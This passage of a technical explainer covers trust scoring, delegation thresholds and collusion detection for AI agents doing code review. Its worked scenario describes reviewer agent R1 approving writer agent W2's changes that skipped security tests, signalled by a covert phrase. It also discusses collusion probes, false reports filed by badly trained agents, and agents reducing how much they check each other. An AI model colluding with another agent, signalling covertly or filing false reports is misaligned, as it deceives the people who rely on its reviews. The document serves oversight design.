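If the company tried only Model B, the approval rate would fall in all three cases, so the company would learn nothing about the cause. Also trying the fresh instance would reveal an arrangement that depends on R1's memory. But an honest blind spot and a harmful habit give the same results in both rows, so no swap can distinguish them.

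The company should check the replacement's first few reviews, because a newcomer can learn the old behaviour. When Cahyono replaced one colluder with a new agent on a different model and kept the reward in place, joint acceptance returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. Without the reward, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the remaining colluder still did in 56% to 99% of its verdicts.

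Replacing the model is therefore more useful for testing the problem than for fixing it. Cahyono had more success addressing the cause. Once complete logs could get through, the agents that had colluded accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. The company should check whether its reviewers have the time and information to follow its rules before it pays for a second model.

Giving one agent a different model also doesn't always lower prices much. Keppo and colleagues replaced one of their two pricing agents with a smaller version of the model, and prices stayed 21% above the competitive level, compared with 22% before. The larger model led and the smaller one followed. Differences in the agents' goals and information had a greater effect than the difference in size. Prices fell to 10% above the competitive level when one agent had immediate profit as its only goal, and to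 7% when one had less information about its rival's past prices. They fell to between 2% and 8% when a language model was paired with a much simpler learning program.

### Attested model identity as evidence

All these comparisons require the company to know which model each agent runs on, but R4's supplier hasn't disclosed R4's model. Suppose R4 approves 18 of 20 changes by W1. The probability that an honest pair would produce at least 18 approvals is 0.0036 with the 60% baseline and 0.21 with the 80% baseline. If the supplier can provide attestation of the model, the company will know which baseline applies. Otherwise, the company should calculate both probabilities and treat the result as undecided.

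The monitor should therefore receive each agent's model identity along with the log, and raise a new question whenever that identity changes. If two agents' identities match, the company should expect them to behave similarly and make similar mistakes. A mismatch is weaker evidence that they differ, because a slightly retrained copy of Model A has a different hash and may keep nearly all of its blind spots. Kim and colleagues found that two related Llama models, one of which also accepts images, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The figure was 99.87% for Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

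The company can check for such a connection without relying on what R4's supplier says about the model, by planting 100 known bugs and giving the same changes to R1 and R4. If each misses ten bugs and their errors are independent, they should have about one miss in common. If they have eight in common, their errors have a correlation of 0.78, and the pair counts as about 1.1 independent reviewers.

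## Setting thresholds and acting on scores and alarms

How the company should act on a score of 0.9 or an alarm about W2 and R1 depends on how serious a mistake would be, so the same 0.9 can be more than enough for one job and far too low for another.

### When to hand over a task

Suppose a job brings a gain G if the agent does it well and a loss L if it fails, and the company gets nothing if it keeps the job back. If the agent succeeds with probability p, handing the job over is worth

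pG − (1 − p)L

on average, which is positive when

p > L / (G + L)

p has to exceed 0.5 if the loss equals the gain, and 0.9 if the loss is nine times the gain. Suppose an agent's review of a payment change saves $200 of an engineer's time, but a missed flaw costs $50,000. The agent then has to succeed more than 99.6% of the time, and under the beta formula it would need 250 payment reviews without a failure for its score to pass that threshold. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, no agent could qualify for a job where the loss is 11 or more times the gain.

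Tomašev and colleagues count negotiation, contracts and verification as overhead in handing over work, and suggest skipping these procedures for small, low-risk tasks. An overhead of h raises the threshold to (L + h)/(G + L). For a job with a gain and a loss of $100 each, an overhead of $20 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6.

The rule works only if the score is a real probability. A beta score estimates one, but AgentMesh's weighted total of five dimensions doesn't. In the simulations in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026), an agent's combined rating estimated how often it succeeded, as long as most raters were honest. The company can test its own scores by checking past jobs it gave to agents that scored about 0.9. About nine in ten of those jobs should have gone well.

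### When checking the work pays

Suppose a check costs c, catches a share d of bad work and never rejects good work. The company then suffers the loss only when the check misses a failure, so the job is worth

pG − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c

Checking the agent is better than trusting it when the cost of the check, c, is less than (1 − p)dL, the average loss that the check prevents. Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, d is the share of failures that the check catches, and L is the loss from an uncaught failure. The table assumes an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, a gain of $100, and a $20 check that catches 80% of failures.

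| Loss from a failure | Value without a check | Value with a check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $80 | $68 | hand over, no check |
| $900 | $0 | $52 | hand over and check |
| $3,000 | −$210 | $10 | hand over and check |
| $10,000 | −$910 | −$130 | keep the job |

The check is the best choice for losses between $250 and $3,500. Above that, it misses too many failures to make the job worthwhile.

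*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) derives a general version of this result, in which a check is worthless if none of its outcomes would change the decision. In the example, a pass raises the chance that the work is good from 90% to 97.8%. That justifies accepting the work only if the loss is less than 45 times the gain, so for losses above $4,500 even a free check would be useless. A check that catches every failure has no such limit, and for any loss of $900 or more it is worth running if it costs less than $90, the average gain from the good work it lets through.

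The company can also choose how thoroughly to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes that obvious errors are cheap to find, while finding deeper ones requires an independent calculation or an expert. The company should therefore stop when another dollar of checking would save less than a dollar. The paper also includes the cost of redoing failed work. If an engineer can redo a rejected $100 job for $60, catching a failure avoids the $900 loss and earns another $40.

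The value of d has to be estimated from the agent's own mistakes. A checker on Model A may catch 80% of planted bugs in general but far fewer of the bugs that W1, which runs on the same model, tends to write.

### Public reputation and private trust

Tomašev and colleagues use "reputation" for an agent's record and "trust" for the threshold that each delegator sets. Suppose R3 has succeeded in 90% of its reviews. A shop that needs page layouts checked, and would lose no more from a failed review than it gains from a successful one, would use R3. A bank whose loss is 50 times its gain needs a 98% success rate and would refuse. Because users with different stakes can reach different decisions from the same record, a registry should publish the record, with counts, dates and types of work, and let each user set the threshold.

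Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, under which agents with little trust face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight. An agent could have standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to undo. For serious tasks, it would get permission for one task at a time, with human approval where appropriate.

The delegation rule gives a starting point for such caps. An agent that succeeds with probability p can take jobs where the loss from failure is less than p/(1 − p) times the gain from success. The limit is nine times the gain for an agent with a score of 0.9, but 2.25 times for W5, whose score is 0.69.

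### AgentMesh's fixed cut-offs

Microsoft's draft suggests the same cut-offs for every job. The last column applies the draft's default decay to an honest agent that starts with a score of 500 and has no work.

| Score | Suggested action | When the idle agent gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 500 or more | allow | at the start |
| 400–499 | none given | within the first hour |
| 300–399 | warn and monitor more closely | just after 50 hours |
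| below 300 | revoke credentials | just after 100 hours |

An agent that finishes work at 6 p.m. on Friday would lose its credentials shortly after 10 p.m. on Tuesday, even though it had made no mistake. It would then have trouble recovering, because it can't earn positive signals while it isn't allowed to act. An operator would have to restore its score or give it supervised work.

The draft's labels also conflict. A score of 500 is enough for an agent to act, but it counts as "high" risk on a separate scale in the same draft. A score of 450 puts an agent in the "probationary" tier, while the handshake reports its trust level as "standard". Microsoft says the lower bar is intentional because the agent has already passed cryptographic verification, but a valid signature is no reason to expect better work.

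These cut-offs are defaults, so the company can keep 500 as a coarse filter and add a threshold for each type of job. It should also decide how an excluded agent gets back in. In simulations from *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, a bad agent received little work once the system identified it. The evidence against it then decayed, other agents used it again, and the system had to flag it again. Requiring a test job before readmission would break that cycle.

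### How agents extend trust to each other

Agents also decide for themselves how much to check. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this with a game in which four agents try to escape by submitting a four-part password. Each agent knows the answer to one part. For each of the other parts, it sees only which agents endorse an answer, and it can pay a coin to check the part itself. A wrong password eliminates the agent that submits it. If nobody submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random. Survivors of a successful escape keep their remaining coins.

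Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and Chen scripted the fourth. The measure of trust was how much less a model checked its teammates than the same model did without memory of earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With a teammate that is always right | Reduction | After the teammate fails in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% | 2.11 |
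| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% | 5.17 |

The four more capable models reduced their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. Checking fell more slowly after a failure. Over ten reliable games that followed a single early failure, GPT-5.1 made almost three times as many checks as it did with a teammate that never failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as it would have with a stranger. Checking declined in later games, but for most models it didn't return to the low level before the run ended. The exception was Sonnet, whose average amount of checking didn't change after the early failure.

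After a failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mainly checked the teammate that had failed, while the two Claude models checked the whole team.

Sonnet aimed more of its later checks at a teammate that had failed twice in a row than at one whose two failures were further apart. The share was 57% when the failures came in games 1 and 2, and 24% when they came in games 1 and 5. A beta score with a forgetting factor of 0.9 ranks the two histories the other way. After 11 games, it gives 0.80 for the consecutive failures and 0.79 for the separate ones, because the failure in game 5 is more recent. A company that uses such a score therefore can't assume that its agents' own caution will match it.

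Constant checking didn't keep agents safe in this game. In the runs with failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked most and survived least often, and 99% of its eliminations happened because nobody submitted a password. But Chen's game penalises indecision by design, so a task where waiting is harmless could favour a cautious model. The evidence is also limited because the puzzles were simple arithmetic, each model had only five runs with the reliable teammate, and several of the models now have successors.

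The experiment suggests an innocent explanation for some of R1's behaviour. R1 might examine W2's changes less closely after a long run of good ones, even if the two are not colluding. This is another reason to have an ordinary program confirm that the required tests ran.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose one episode in 1,000 is collusive. In 100,000 episodes, a detector with 45% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, like the improved version of the free-choice probe, would raise 45 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

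| Detector | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% recall, 1% false alarms | 45 | 999 | 4% |
| 86% recall, 1% false alarms | 86 | 999 | 8% |
| 70% recall, 0.1% false alarms | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| Two independent detectors like the first, both raising an alarm | 20 | 10 | 67% |

The second and third rows use results for the strengthened probe in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*. A stricter threshold lowers its recall somewhat but removes nine-tenths of the false alarms. However, the probe mainly detects the instruction to collude, so in practice more of its alarms could be about agents that were told to collude but refused. The last row holds only if the two detectors make independent errors, which is unlikely if they read the same activations. Even with independent errors, the pair would miss four out of five collusive episodes.

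A stricter threshold also requires more data. The company needs at least 99 known honest episodes to set a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate, and at least 999 for a 0.1% rate. Mohsin and Rahman found that the promised rate no longer held when the agents' instructions were reworded, so the company should reset the threshold after rewriting its prompts.

People who handle mostly false alarms may stop looking carefully. Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers who receive too many requests may start to approve them by habit. With 22 false alarms for every correct one, an engineer could dismiss every alarm without reading it and be right 96% of the time. The company can test whether engineers are still reading carefully by adding a few staged cases of collusion to the queue.

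### A graded response

The delegation rule also applies to alarms. If a measure costs C when the agents are honest and saves B when they are colluding, it is worth taking when the probability of collusion exceeds C/(B + C). Suppose undetected collusion would cost the company $10,000. Closing a private channel costs $300 in slower work, so it is worth doing when the probability of collusion is above about 3%. Suspending two agents costs $5,000, which raises the threshold to about 33%. At a probability of 4%, the company should close the channel but keep the agents working.

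It can then take six steps, in this order.

1. **Log more.** The company saves both agents' messages, memory and exact model versions at each review. This does an honest agent little harm, and later steps depend on it.
2. **Close private channels.** The agents may still write to each other where others can read it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists this among several limits on an agent's capabilities, along with removing shared memory and withdrawing tools.
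3. **Run the replay test.** The reviewer repeats its decisions with the suspicious messages removed. Suppose a strong result turns up for 60% of colluding pairs and 2% of honest ones. It would multiply the odds of collusion by 30 and raise the probability from 4% to 57%.
4. **Suspend the agents.** At 57%, suspension pays. It is also reversible, unlike revocation.
5. **Have a person review the case.** The reviewer needs the saved records and should look for innocent explanations, such as a shared instruction that tells both agents to skip a test.
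6. **Allow an appeal.** The agent's sponsor should be able to see the evidence and put the case to somebody who didn't order the suspension.

Some cases are too urgent for this sequence. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers that cancel an agent's credentials when its score drops suddenly or a detector flags it. If a breaker responded to every alarm from the first detector, 96% of its interventions would be against honest agents. The company could reserve the breaker for irreversible actions, such as sending a payment, and delay the rest.

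The steps the company can take also depend on who controls the agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations govern under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The company can suspend its own six agents at once. It can shut the other four out of its repository, but needs a contract to obtain their logs or have their owners run a replay. In an open market, it may only be able to stop dealing with an agent.

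### When an alarm should lower a score

An unconfirmed alarm should not change an agent's trust score. If each review has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, an honest agent with 100 reviews a month has a 63% chance of at least one. If each alarm deducted 100 points, an honest agent with 500 reviews a month would lose about 500 points, and the busiest agents would lose the most.

The company can record the suspicion separately from the agent's score. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives each agent in its simulated markets a status of clear, under review, penalised or rehabilitated, and notices about fines and how to recover. An agent under review could lose its private channels but keep its score. Once a person has confirmed the misconduct, the company should lower the score and correct any good ratings the agent earned through the misconduct. If an appeal succeeds, the company should restore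 the points, including any that AgentMesh took from the agent's contacts.

Without safeguards, anyone who can trigger an alarm can damage a competitor. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this danger in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, using language-model agents that could report each other for breaking rules. They simulated social media marketing, competing chatbot services and a shared fishery. Half the agents in each simulation were badly behaved. Some of these ran on models trained on bad advice and insecure code, and nobody had told them to misuse the reports.

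At first, any agent that was reported was removed. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the agents trained on bad data filed many false reports, and honest agents were removed nearly as fast as dishonest ones. In the fishery, the same kind of agents reported mostly real violations, probably because overfishing by others reduced their own catch.

Checking each report before acting on it improved the results in every setting with these agents. But removing any agent whose report failed the check sometimes made them worse, because honest agents make mistakes too. In one chatbot setting, this rule did worse than removing agents at random.

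The most consistent rule kept a reliability score for each reporter. With v valid and f false reports, it is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

so each additional false report costs more than the last. A new reporter starts at 2/3. With k set to 3, one that has filed five valid and five false reports drops to 7/53, or 0.13. If all reports counted equally, it would still have 0.54. A reporter with a low score can't trigger a check alone. This rule came first or second in 11 of 12 settings, though all of them were simulations with agents that Ye and Steinhardt had made either good or bad.

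The share of hostile raters also matters. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, agents that gave honest peers the worst rating did almost no harm while they were a minority, but as they approached half of all raters, the system flagged nearly every honest agent. Six of the nine agents that could rate R3 run on Model A, so one prompt that fools Model A could create a hostile majority. The company should count those six agents as a single source when they all complain at once.

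An attacker could also get an honest agent flagged by inviting it to collude, since some detectors flag even agents that refuse. The investigator therefore has to find out who sent the invitation and what the flagged agent did next.

### One week with the ten agents

On Monday, R1 challenges W5, verifies its signature and finds its key in the registry, so W5 can start. R4 passes because the company has switched off AgentMesh's default score decay. R4 last worked at nine on Wednesday, when its score was 620, and 120 idle hours of decay would have cut that to 380 and kept R4 out. The company lets R4 review only page layouts because the supplier still hasn't disclosed R4's model.

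On Tuesday, three jobs arrive, each worth $100. A failure in the first, a page layout, would cost $100. W5's success rate of 69% is high enough for this job, and the $20 check is worth buying because it prevents an average loss of $25. A failure in the second, a payment change, would cost $3,000. The company gives this job to W1, which succeeds 90% of the time, and has R3 check the work because R3 runs on a different model. A failure in the third could cost $10,000, so an engineer does it.

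The agents complete about 250 reviews a week, so the company expects two or three false alarms. By Wednesday afternoon it has three alarms, about W1 and R2, W3 and R2, and W2 and R1. It places all three pairs under review, saves their records and closes their private channels, but doesn't change any agent's score.

On Thursday, R2 makes the same decisions when the company removes the writers' comments, so the first two pairs get their channels back. Without W2's phrase, however, R1 changes eight of its 20 approvals to rejections and one rejection to an approval. The company suspends W2 and R1, and includes the word "security" in the reason so that reactivation needs an override. It also clears the stored handshake results.

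On Friday, Lena, the head of engineering, reads the saved reviews. W2 used the phrase only in changes that skipped the slow security test, and R1 approved those changes without opening the files. The phrase isn't in either agent's instructions, and new reviewers running on Model A reject most of the same changes. Lena confirms the collusion and records the bad approvals.

AgentMesh's default penalty would take 100 points from each offender and another 15 for its contact with the other offender. W2 would drop from 760 to 645 and R1 from 800 to 685, so both could return to work immediately. The company keeps them suspended. The same rule takes 22.5 points from each of the other eight agents. R3's sponsor appeals that afternoon, pointing out that R3 rejected two of W2's changes during the week. The company returns the points to all eight.
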